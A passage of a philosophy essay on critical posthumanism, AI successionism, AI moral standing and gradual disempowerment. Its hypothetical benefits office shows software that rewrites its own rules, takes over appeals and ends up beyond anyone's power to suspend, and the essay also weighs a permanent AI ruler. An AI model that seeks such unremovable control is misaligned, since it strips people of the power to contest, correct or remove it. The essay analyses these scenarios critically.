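| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten humans only | 100 | 100 |
| A hundred AI minds only | 1,000 | 0 |
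| All of them, with plenty of power | 1,100 | 100 |
| Ten humans and fifty AI minds, with scarce power | 600 | 100 |

On the total view, the best outcome is the one with the largest sum of welfare. When power is plentiful, coexistence is best, because removing the humans would lower the total from 1,100 to 1,000. Even a strict utilitarian has a reason to replace humans only when power is scarce, because the power that supports one human with a welfare of 10 could instead support five AI minds with 50 between them. The AI minds in this example are no wiser or happier than the humans and differ only in needing less power. A utilitarian who cared about average welfare instead would be indifferent, since the average is 10 in every outcome as long as the AI minds can feel.

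Another view gives all existing beings equal claims against being killed or subjugated. The ten humans exist and the AI minds do not yet, so killing the humans would wrong ten people and leaving them alone would wrong nobody, however many minds could replace them. Once the AI minds are running, they have the same claims, and the humans may not switch off fifty of them to make room for ten grandchildren.

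The claims view also accounts for disempowerment, which the total view leaves out. Suppose the AI minds take charge of the island and keep the humans as content as before. With plenty of power, total welfare is still 1,100, so a total utilitarian has no objection. But the ten humans now live at the AI minds' discretion, like the slave with a kind master in Krook's example.

On a third view, the aim is coexistence, and new kinds of mind are acceptable as long as they leave existing beings enough to live on and the freedom to run their own affairs. When power is scarce, this means accepting 600 units of welfare when 1,000 were possible. A total utilitarian would call this a waste, but the minds that would have enjoyed the other 400 units don't exist, so they can't miss them. The main difficulty comes later, when both populations want to grow and someone has to divide the power between them.

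If the AI minds feel nothing, replacement is wrong on the total view, because it would bring the total down to zero. It is still wrong on the other views too. A total utilitarian's answer therefore depends on whether the AI minds can feel, which nobody knows. If *p* is the probability that they can, replacement produces an expected total of 1,000*p*, which is better than leaving the ten humans alone whenever *p* is above 10 per cent. With a million AI minds instead of a hundred, the threshold falls to one in 100,000. A sensible utilitarian would also count other harms, such as the terror the policy would cause, but with enough machines, she could still conclude that a very small chance that they feel outweighs ten certain human lives.

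### The moral standing of AI systems

According to the account that *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (Fernandez, Kyosovska and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard, a being has moral standing only if it can suffer. To qualify, an AI system would therefore have to be conscious, and probably also sentient, meaning that some of its experiences feel good or bad to it. The paper also mentions rival accounts that stress intelligence instead. AI systems would fare much better under those, but a critical posthumanist who accepted them would bring back the ranking she wanted to abolish.

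People disagree about whether a machine could meet the standard. Some think consciousness does not depend on what a thing is made of, so silicon could support it as well as flesh. Others think only living things can be conscious, perhaps because consciousness needs particular biological structures or processes such as metabolism. Fernandez and colleagues lean towards the first position, mainly to keep the possibility open. Asking a machine whether it is conscious does not help much, because a language model trained on human writing will produce sentences about its feelings whether or not it has any.

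The dispute became practical in 2025. That August, Anthropic gave some of its Claude models the ability to end persistently abusive conversations, in case the models have welfare to protect. The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, argued that companies should avoid building systems that merely seem conscious, because users would demand rights for them. As of 2026, there is no agreed test for determining whether either company is right.

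Fernandez and colleagues think the worse mistake would be to treat conscious AI systems as if they felt nothing, because the suffering could exceed that of animals on farms and in laboratories. They think it would be less bad to believe wrongly that AI systems are conscious, though people might then give up power and resources for things that cannot benefit. On the island, this second mistake would mean removing ten people for a hundred machines that are not conscious.

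They recommend that nobody deliberately build conscious AI until researchers understand the question better. This advice fits the claims view well, because a company may seriously wrong a conscious mind by switching it off but wrongs no such mind by never creating one. The advice also protects both humans and machines, so nobody has to think humans superior to follow it.

### Whether an AI could be "one of us"

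Some AI systems might count as part of humanity. If so, humanity could survive even if those systems replaced biological humans. Sauchelli's *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* connects this possibility to a philosophical dispute about what a person is. Animalists say that each of us is an organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. Supporters of the psychological approach say that each of us is a mind or self, and they use imaginary brain transplants to argue for this. If a woman's brain were moved to another body, and the person who woke up had her memories and character, many people would say that she had changed bodies, not that someone else had acquired her memories.

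Animalists cannot count any computer as one of us, but supporters of the psychological approach could if its mind were enough like a human one. Sauchelli complains that writers on existential risk rarely say whom they mean by "us". Ord wants "humanity" to include any new kinds of moral agents that people give rise to, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves is not concerned by the mere fact that our descendants might evolve into a different species. Sauchelli thinks the difficulty is finding a definition that includes such descendants but excludes a dangerous AI.

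Whether an AI system counts as one of us matters less than this argument suggests. If one that did count killed everyone else, we could say that humanity had survived, but billions of people would still be dead, and each of them had a claim not to be killed.

### Loyalty to one's own kind

In "The Human Prejudice" (2006), Bernard Williams starts by rejecting Sidgwick's phrase "the point of view of the universe". He thinks the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant to it. They are important to one another, and "she is a human being" can be a reason to help someone regardless of how clever she is. Williams then imagines wise and benevolent aliens who study humanity and conclude that things would go better without it. He thinks the remaining question for a human is which side she is on.

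*Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), an article from Speaking of Research, a group that defends animal experiments, applies the same question to an invasion by hostile aliens. Loyalty to humans is hardly needed in that case, because people may defend themselves against anyone who attacks them. Loyalty does matter in Williams's own version, where the aliens mean well, which makes that version relevant to a benevolent AI. But the article's source will not reassure a critical posthumanist, because the loyalty that protects humans from aliens can also excuse what humans do to monkeys.

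The usual objection is that racists appeal to loyalty too. *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau 2016) defends Williams against the philosopher Julian Savulescu, who makes this comparison and adds that a being's species is an arbitrary fact about it. Savulescu also objects that Williams relies on a disputed theory of reasons, on which a person has a reason to do something only if it connects with what she already cares about. On that theory, someone like Land, who cares nothing for humanity, may have no reason to take its side against AI.

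In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander answers the comparison with racism using the example of Native Americans who did not want English colonists to wipe them out. He thinks it would be very strange to call them racist. He is right, but his example supports the claims view better than it supports loyalty. Both sides were loyal to their own people, but only the colonists were taking land and lives that belonged to others.

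Williams's rejection of a cosmic point of view also proves less than he wants. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, points out that someone can judge from an ordinary human point of view that humans are not more important than other animals. MacCormack makes this judgment, and she has never claimed to make it from a cosmic point of view.

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher, reaches a position similar to Williams's with less theory. In *why i am not a successionist* she concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She opposes successionism because she prefers her own kind, just as she prefers her family to strangers with similar traits. She would not agree to sterilise or kill her relatives so that smarter and kinder people could replace them. She values her children for themselves, not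 for the grandchildren they might produce. She considers this preference hardwired by biology.

A commenter on the post answered that he has a hardwired preference for hurting people who oppose him, and works hard to suppress it. Another replied that people can reject an impulse that undermines their other aims and still keep one that has no downside for them. But preferring humans might have a downside, since a world reserved entirely for humans would have no room for AI systems that could feel.

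Panickssery makes a better argument in her replies. She says that it would be odd to ask other people to prefer her family to theirs, but that nearly everyone can agree on a right to prefer their own, and on wanting the species to continue. This makes the argument political rather than biological. If most living people do not want a successor, nobody has the authority to impose one on them, whether or not they have good reasons for not wanting one.

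Her idea of "her own kind" is also less biological than it first appears. She might accept uploaded descendants if the simulation were faithful and included every generation in full, and she thinks she might edit her own genes step by step if she could reflect on each change. Hayles would doubt that the uploads were faithful, but they agree that humans can change without being replaced.

### Valuing particular things

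*Rescuing conservatism*, by the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), defends a bias towards keeping valuable things, even when something more valuable could take their place. Cohen distinguishes two ways of valuing a thing for more than the amount of value it has. A visitor may value an old bridge as the particular bridge it is, while a villager may value it because her husband proposed to her there. Neither would be satisfied if a slightly more beautiful bridge replaced it.

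Cohen thinks that people who would happily swap a valuable thing for a better one treat it as a mere container for its value. Someone can intend to use a car until a better one comes along, but a groom who promises to cherish his wife until someone better comes along doesn't understand what "cherish" means. The argument also applies to statues, colleges and forests, so it can apply to humans without ranking them above anything else.

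Nebel objects that Cohen's principle gives people reasons they don't have, such as a reason to preserve a sandcastle for ever, or to prolong a pleasant sensation when a more pleasant one could follow it. The principle also gives no reason to restore what has been lost. Nebel imagines that All Souls, Cohen's Oxford college, starts to admit undergraduates, host children's parties and release Christian rock records. A conservative ought to want the old college back, but Cohen's principle gives him a reason only to preserve the new one, because it now exists and presumably has some value.

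Cohen's principle is a good defence against an AI takeover that has not happened yet, but a poor guide for people living after one, when the same problem would arise. If AI systems had pushed humans aside and built a civilisation with some value of its own, the principle would require people to conserve that civilisation and would give them no reason to recover their former influence.

The bias also has limits, since Cohen thinks existing value carries extra weight but can still be outweighed. That extra weight may be enough to justify keeping a painting rather than replacing it with a slightly better one, but successionists promise vastly more value. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, adds that someone who judges acts by their outcomes can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's history as part of its value. That person could then count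 human history too, but the value of a large enough population of AI minds might still outweigh it.

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler offers one alternative, on which people have reason to preserve a thing because they value it. According to Nebel, Scheffler thinks that valuing requires acquaintance, so nobody can yet value AI successors the way they value the people they know. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, likewise starts from the pain of severing attachments. These theories describe human feelings about replacement well, but the reasons they supply could weaken if the feelings did. If AI companions slowly won most people's affection, attachment might become a reason to favour the machines.

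Nebel's own proposal is more useful, because it gives the claims view the foundation it needs and directly answers the worry about replaceability. He thinks that some things are worth caring about for their own sakes, and that we have reason to preserve such a thing when continuing to exist is good for it. A forty-year-old woman who dies now loses something, because her life as a whole would have gone better if it had continued. Many philosophers hold that coming into existence is never better for someone than never existing, because if they had never existed, there would have been nobody to be worse off. On this view, the hundred AI minds lose nothing if the company never runs them, whereas the ten islanders would lose a great deal by dying.

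Shiller's coal example shows a problem with Nebel's answer to replaceability. If people have reason to care only about what is good for those who exist or will exist anyway, it is hard to say what is wrong with burning the coal. Someone who accepts Nebel's answer therefore needs another principle for future generations. But Nebel is trying to explain why existing things are worth preserving, not to cover the whole of ethics.

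### Why there should be humans in a thousand years

The claims of living people cannot explain what would be wrong with everyone deciding to have no children. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die, many of them horribly, even if humanity does not go extinct. The main difference extinction makes is that no one survives them. Philosophers disagree about why that matters.

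Frick (2017), in *On the survival of humanity*, contrasts two answers to why humanity should survive. The first is that there is reason to maximise the number of happy lives. Successionists can use this answer too, since AI minds could supply the happy lives. The second is that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake, and that people respond properly to this value by sustaining humanity into the future. Frick compares humanity to natural wonders and great works of art. Someone who values the Great Barrier Reef wants it to last, and would not see an aquarium with more fish as making up for its loss.

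This gives critical posthumanists what they lacked against MacCormack, a reason to continue the species even if its ending would wrong no individual. It does not require humans to be better than reefs. It also does not oblige anyone to have children, because in a population of billions enough people want them anyway.

The weak point is the meaning of "humanity". *‘Humanity’* observes that Frick ends by asking what humanity's survival would mean, without giving a positive answer. Few people, when pressed, think that humanity is simply the set of humans now alive. If it is something like a culture or a way of thinking, AI heirs might be able to carry it on.

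Lavazza and Vilaça (2024), in *Human Extinction and AI*, take this step. They hold that humans collectively have "absolute intrinsic value" and that people should protect them from extinction. But if a climate disaster or an incurable virus threatened to kill everyone, they propose building humanoid robots to inherit humanity's best characteristics. They suggest that even a superintelligence that had destroyed humanity might count as a "super-successor", because humans had made and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother and went on to have descendants. They also think robots without consciousness might preserve human knowledge for visiting aliens.

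The robots would be a reasonable last resort, much like a time capsule. The comparison with Cain fails because his descendants did nothing to make up for Abel's death. Lavazza and Vilaça also rely on the philosopher Guy Kahane, who assumes that humans are far more valuable than other sentient beings on Earth. If what matters is the value in humans, and machines can carry that value, then valuing humans highly is a reason to build machines that can preserve that value for longer than humans can.

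Handfield argues in *A good exit* that the main reasons to prolong the species come from the attachments and projects of its final generations, and that impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening its end. Our descendants may then face a tragic conflict between these two kinds of reasons. Even if he is right, his argument does not support a deadline for people alive now, who are not among the final generations unless they end the species themselves.

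### What critical posthumanists can use

Of all these grounds, the claims of existing beings fit critical posthumanism best. They protect an otter or a hen as well as a human, and they would protect an AI system that could suffer. Braidotti's objection to rule by a few and Herbrechter's multispecies justice already assume similar claims. Because these claims also count against subjugation, they can support human control over human affairs as well as human survival. They do not support human control over the affairs of other beings, but step (2) gives no reason why an objection to disempowerment would have to justify that.

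Colebrook, who denies that the human species has intrinsic value, would reject Frick's argument. Herbrechter would find it much harder to reject because he cares about biodiversity. Someone who thinks the extinction of orangutans would be a loss beyond the deaths of individual orangutans can hardly deny the same of humans, who are also great apes. The comparison also supports the case against disempowerment. Conservationists do not think they have saved orangutans if the last few live in a zoo, because they want them to live as orangutans do, in a forest. Similarly, humans argue about how to live and change their minds, so a reserve where they could no longer do this would preserve rather little of what Frick wants to sustain.

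Cohen's conservatism also suits a posthumanist who wants to protect rivers and endangered languages, although she will want to check which existing things are valuable before conserving them. Panickssery's preference can count in a democratic decision like any other, whether or not anyone else shares it.

Williams's view is the hardest to accommodate because he treats being human as a reason in itself. Haraway comes closest to him when she asks people to make kin beyond their own species, since she also starts from ties to particular creatures rather than from total welfare. But she lets people choose their kin, and some people already describe a chatbot as a friend or a spouse. If they count it as kin, loyalty to kin gives them no reason to put humans first. They would have to rely on what their other kin can claim from new kin, which includes not being killed or ruled by it.

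## Whether a theory of shared agency can object to its loss

People who complain of being ruled have to be able to say who is ruling whom. Critical posthumanists who believe in distributed agency may find this difficult, because they think that people never acted independently of their tools. Critics can therefore object that a theory of shared agency cannot identify who loses power when AI systems take over, or what power they lose. This form of the charge is harder to answer, and it applies even if every existing being has a claim not to be subjugated.

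### How theorists divide up an action

The French sociologist Bruno Latour used the word "actant" for anything, human or not, that makes a difference to what happens. One of his examples is the speed bump. Many drivers ignore a "slow down" sign outside a school, but when the council installs a speed bump, nearly all drivers brake, mostly to protect their suspension. Latour thought it would be a mistake to credit the safer street to the drivers alone or the council alone, because neither produced it without the bump.

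Karen Barad, a physicist and feminist theorist, goes further and denies that people and things start out separate. Barad borrows an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which someone feels her way across a dark room with a stick. If she grips the stick firmly, it works as part of her body and she feels the furniture through it. If she holds it loosely, she feels the stick itself as an object. The stick alone doesn't determine where she ends and the room begins. Barad calls drawing such a boundary an "agential cut", and holds that agency belongs to the whole situation rather than to one side of the cut.

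Hayles's version is the most relevant to AI. *Can Computers Create Meanings* (Hayles, 2019) describes "cognitive assemblages", in which information, interpretations and meanings circulate among people and computers. One example is a proposed robot for docking with satellites. It estimates a satellite's position from camera images, builds a description of the scene, interprets it using stored knowledge of how such scenes change, and plans its approach. Engineers design the robot and people oversee it, but it must handle unexpected events in orbit on its own, which spares astronauts a dangerous job. *Ethics for cognitive assemblages* (Hayles, 2022) says that such assemblages now do most of the work in developed countries, and that "alarmingly few" ethical frameworks suit them.

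### The harder form of the charge

The critic can argue as follows.

1. To be disempowered is to lose a power to act that one had before.
2. If agency is distributed, individuals never had such a power, because networks of people and devices produced every action.
3. Networks of people and devices will still produce every action after AI systems have taken over most of the work.
4. So an AI takeover disempowers nobody.

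On this reasoning, replacing clerks with AI is one more rearrangement, like replacing their ledgers with typewriters.

Some theorists have noticed the problem. In *Drone Form and Techno-Futurities*, Ganguly (2024) writes that in drone warfare the human being with an inner life and a capacity for ethical action comes to look "eminently dispensable". She asks whether moral responsibility also recedes once people hand life-and-death decisions to machine vision. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel come close to answering yes when they discuss texts written with language models. In a passage quoted in *Towards a Posthumanist Critique of Large Language Models* (Celis Bueno and Markelj, 2024), they argue that the critique of the autonomous author "undermines the very notions of authority, authorship, and responsibility". If nobody is responsible for a text written with AI, it is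 hard to see who would be responsible for an eviction decided with it.

In *What is digital humanism*, Carrigan sides with the critic on this point. He largely shares the posthumanist objections to humanism as a cultural tradition, but he thinks any effective critique also needs "ontological humanism", roughly the view that human beings really exist as agents with powers of their own.

### Unequal shares

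Premise (2) overstates what distributed agency implies. Even if nobody acts alone, people can still have power, and some can have more than others. A couple with a joint bank account share the money in it. If the husband changes the password without telling his wife, she loses access to it, and she can object to that even though the money was never hers alone.

Hayles makes room for such differences in her book *Unthought*, where she warns readers not to picture an assemblage as "an amorphous blob". Its sensors, its moving parts and the thinking of its members give the interactions a precise structure. An observer can therefore describe who was able to do what before a change and who is able to do it afterwards. Five questions bring out the differences that matter most:

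- Who can contest a decision and have someone reconsider it?
- Who can refuse to go along with it?
- Who can repair the damage if it was wrong?
- Who can reverse it, and stop using the system that produced it?
- Who bears the harm in the meantime?

One can ask all of these questions without assuming that people act without help. A tenant who contests an eviction needs a form, a lawyer, a court and probably a bus. If the government abolishes legal aid, she loses much of her power to contest it, although her mind and will have not changed. A theorist of distributed agency should see this loss at once, even if it could be easy to miss for someone who thinks of freedom as a property of the individual will.

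Celis Bueno and Markelj warn that a theory that blurs the boundaries between nature, culture and technology without tracking who has power over whom may become complicit in a project of "total control". They call language models "control assemblages", because the companies behind them can use the arrangement as leverage. But they also place all the components, including developers, moderators, graphics processors, cables and cooling water, on one "horizontal ontological plane". A theorist who stops there cannot explain why a moderator's poor position is an injustice while a cable's is not. To explain it, the theorist also has to ask which components can be harmed, as the moderator can.

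### A benefits office in four steps

Suppose Rosa cleans offices at irregular hours and claims housing benefit from her city. Over ten years, the benefits office gives more and more of its work to software.

| What the software does | Who can change the outcome for Rosa | Who pays for a mistake |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sorts files | Any clerk | Rosa, who waits longer |
| Recommends payment or refusal | A caseworker, if she has time | Rosa, and any caseworker who spends time on a correction |
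| Decides automatically | A tribunal, months later | Rosa, until the tribunal rules |
| Rewrites its own rules and hears appeals | Nobody | Rosa, with no prospect of redress |

When the software only sorts files, it puts Rosa's near the bottom, because payslips from three employers make her case "complex". A posthumanist has no reason to object to a machine sharing the work, since card indexes already did, but she can ask who decided that irregular work is complex. Van Dijk (2020), in *Post-human interaction design, yes, but cautiously*, imagines a household robot whose neural network tells cats from people. Engineers chose the two categories and trained the network until it reproduced them, though the robot's owners might think the network learned the distinction by itself. Someone at a software company likewise chose the category "complex". *Artificial Intelligence Technologies and Practical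 Normativity/Normality* adds that much apparent machine agency is human work that the design process has hidden, including the work of the "ghost workers" who prepare training data. Tracing how agency is distributed can therefore reveal more people who are responsible. At this stage, Rosa can simply phone a clerk, who can move her file.

The office then lets the software recommend whom to pay. It recommends refusing Rosa because she earned too much in one unusually busy month. Her caseworker can overrule it but rarely does, because she has six minutes for each case and must justify every disagreement in writing. The city tells journalists that a human makes every decision. A posthumanist is well placed to see why this is misleading, because she never believed that caseworkers decided alone. She would consider the time limit, the written justification and the software together, and conclude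 that the caseworker still has the same job title but has lost most of her power to reject a recommendation.

She can also ask whom the software serves. Van Dijk compares the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, to a spy's camera disguised as a pen. He thinks the Roomba extends the senses of data scientists at commercial companies rather than those of the people whose floor it cleans. The recommendation software may similarly extend the finance department's reach into the caseworker's office.

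Next, the office lets the software decide. Rosa gets a letter refusing her claim, though nobody has read her file. She can appeal to a tribunal, but an appeal takes four months and her landlord will wait only one month for the rent. The posthumanist can object that the office has shifted the burden of correcting its mistakes onto the people least able to bear it. This happened in Australia, where the government's Robodebt scheme estimated welfare recipients' earnings by averaging their annual income across the year. Many people with irregular work received demands for money they did not owe and had to prove the error. In 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and it later refunded hundreds of millions of dollars.

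People can keep the power to reverse decisions even when machines act too fast for anyone to intervene. Electronic Book Review's *Algorithm, Thought, and the Humanities* quotes Hayles on trading algorithms, which decide in milliseconds and so leave a "temporal gap between human and technical cognition". In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. No trader could have contested the algorithms' decisions during the crash, but the exchanges cancelled thousands of trades afterwards and regulators introduced automatic pauses.

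In her 2019 essay, Hayles writes that computers "act as ethical agents" but that responsibility stays with the humans who design, implement and maintain them. She gives little argument for the second claim, and it may look like an unacknowledged return to humanism. *Beyond Personhood* (2024) offers a reason for it, arguing that an AI system cannot be held accountable, so people should treat it as the outcome of a political process and ask whether that process was legitimate. The paper's argument relies on the view that AI is not an agent at all, which Hayles would reject. She can still accept the conclusion, because only the council and its suppliers can apologise to Rosa for the letter, pay her arrears or withdraw the software.

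Finally, the city lets the system rewrite its own rules every night to reduce mistaken payments. The system also takes over appeals because it is quicker than the tribunal, which the city closes. The caseworkers retire. When the council eventually votes to suspend the system, nobody has the access or knowledge to do so. Each step saved money and looked sensible, as one would expect from the argument about gradual disempowerment.

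Agency in this office is still shared, since claimants supply the data and technicians keep the servers running. But the people the system harms cannot now do anything about it. Rosa can no longer appeal, the caseworker can no longer disagree, and the voters no longer control a service they pay for. Although none of them ever held these powers alone, they have still lost them. The posthumanist can therefore say who has been disempowered and which powers they have lost.

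Van Dijk's point about hidden human categories helps less at this stage. Hayles describes AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. After 70 hours it beat an earlier champion program by 100 games to 0. People had specified the rules and the goal of winning, but nobody had chosen its strategies. Likewise, the city chose the target of fewer mistaken payments, but nobody chose the rule used to refuse Rosa. Hayles adds that reconstructing everything that happened in such a program is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible. Even a sympathetic engineer might therefore be unable to give Rosa a reason.

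### Whether posthumanists welcomed AI too quickly

In *Humanism strikes back*, Cadman, Tanner and Pang (2025) argue that posthumanist scholars have been too enthusiastic about AI because it seemed to unsettle humanist ideas. They want their colleagues to recognise "technical self-development", in which technology develops without human supervision, as different in kind from other material agency. On this view, a theorist who respects the agency of rivers and fungi should not treat the benefits system as just another example.

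They are right that it doesn't belong there, but lack of supervision cannot be the whole difference, because rivers also change course unsupervised. A more important difference is that the city built the system to judge people and gave its judgements the force of law. The system could be just as oppressive with fixed rules, provided nobody could overrule them. Self-development makes matters worse because people who might have corrected the system find it harder to understand.

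Cadman, Tanner and Pang also warn that posthumanists may end up promoting technologies that strengthen humanism and anthropocentrism. Van Dijk shows how this could happen. A typical smart object measures the world outside it, represents what it has measured, reaches a judgement and then acts. This is Descartes's picture of the mind, detached from the world and trying to control it, which posthumanists rejected as an account of human beings. Designers who call smart objects companions with lives of their own may therefore be promoting this picture when they think they are making room for nonhuman agents. Van Dijk wants to discard this "Humanist bathwater" but keep the idea of a human being who makes sense of the world through a living body. He asks designers to demand AI with a different structure that supports communities, but he says little about how it would work.

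Celis Bueno and Markelj would find van Dijk's position too human-centred, because he regards smart objects as things people think with. They make a similar complaint about the linguist Emily Bender, who holds that language models produce text without meaning anything by it and that people must maintain the distinction between human and machine language. Celis Bueno and Markelj reply that intelligence and meaning arise from the connections between people and machines. This disagreement makes little difference to Rosa. Whether or not her refusal letter means anything, she needs someone who will read her answer and can change the decision.

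Enthusiasm for technology can also enter posthumanism without anyone arguing for it. Bartosch (2021), in *The Transhumanist Creep*, collects examples from education, such as the gleaming cyborgs on the covers of scholarly books and a lesson in which pupils describe their perfect robot. He borrows the idea of "creep" from Brett Frischmann and Evan Selinger, who argue that many small, reasonable choices about technology can add up to something nobody would have chosen. Bartosch admits his evidence is circumstantial. But the benefits office developed in the same way, so officials would need to ask the five questions each time they gave the software a new task, not only after it was running the office.

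### Whether refusal brings back the autonomous subject

A critic may object that contesting and refusing require a person with her own will who stands apart from the system, which is the idea of the person that posthumanists claim to have dismantled.

Drawing on the philosopher Richard Rorty, Herbrechter (2024) offers part of a reply in *Dehumanisation or Humanism Without Humans*. He writes that people need to know what they want and fight for it, without resting their case on moral superiority or human exceptionalism. Rorty thought that solidarity depends on "little, superficial similarities", such as cherishing one's parents and children, which humans share with many other animals. But the critic's point is about whether people are separate from one another and from their machines, not whether they are superior, so it needs a different answer.

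An individual must be distinct to refuse, but need not be self-sufficient. A toddler who depends on her parents for nearly everything can still refuse her spinach. A horse can refuse to jump a fence. Striking workers refuse together, and few of them could do it alone.

Some theorists deny even this much separateness. Celis Bueno and Markelj follow the media theorist Erich Hörl, who holds that relations come before the things they relate. A company could exploit this view by arguing that Rosa was part of the system that refused her claim, and that by supplying the data she in a sense took part in the refusal. Barad would object that whoever draws a boundary has to answer for what it excludes. That is a good principle, but it helps Rosa only if she is already someone distinct who can be excluded. A simpler reply is that Rosa is still the one who may lose her flat, however the company describes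 her.

So critical posthumanists have to accept that there are individuals for whom things can go badly and who can resist. Carrigan is right that critique needs at least this. Accepting it is hardly humanism, because the horse is also such an individual. Herbrechter, who thinks a body must be somewhat distinct from its surroundings, already accepts that such individuals exist, and so does Hayles. Talovic (2026) looks for a similar middle position in a dissertation on subjectivity, finding both human sovereignty and the familiar ways of dispersing it inadequate. A theorist who insists that there are only relations has no good answer to the harder charge.

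### Good government for every species

Suppose instead that an AI system governs well for people, otters and forests. It hears every appeal fairly, corrects its mistakes within a day and compensates anyone it has harmed. Rosa gets her money on time. *Towards a critical posthumanist perspective on participatory design* proposes judging technologies such as companion robots by their effects on the people involved and their relationships, and says designers should work with users to learn what those effects are. By that standard, this AI might do better than any government in history.

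Whether the AI passes the five-question test depends on whether people can remove it. If they can, they have appointed a very good administrator, and a posthumanist has no general reason to object. Some defenders of human control will think this permits too much automation. If people cannot remove the AI, they can contest each of its decisions but not its role as the judge of their complaints, so it fails the question about reversal.

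It would also fail Herbrechter's test of keeping future decisions open, however well it had governed so far. *Posthuman Ethics for AI* (2025) objects to centralised and unchecked technological power and calls for more experiments with other ways of governing AI, which people cannot carry out under a ruler they can never replace.

The otters make the case harder. They have never been able to contest human decisions or remove human governments, so permanent rule by AI would take no such power from them and might give them cleaner rivers. Human guardians can speak for a river, as they do for the Whanganui, but their role depends on laws that people can repeal. An AI steward that people could vote out would face the same difficulty, since voters might well remove it if it protected otters by restricting building and farming.

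A human exceptionalist can settle this conflict quickly by putting human self-government first. A critical posthumanist has to weigh self-government against the lives of the otters, and if human rule were destructive enough, she might conclude that the AI should stay. She therefore has a real objection to permanent AI rule, but other interests could outweigh it. She could at least insist on trying a steward that people can remove before agreeing to one they can't, because they could still change their minds.
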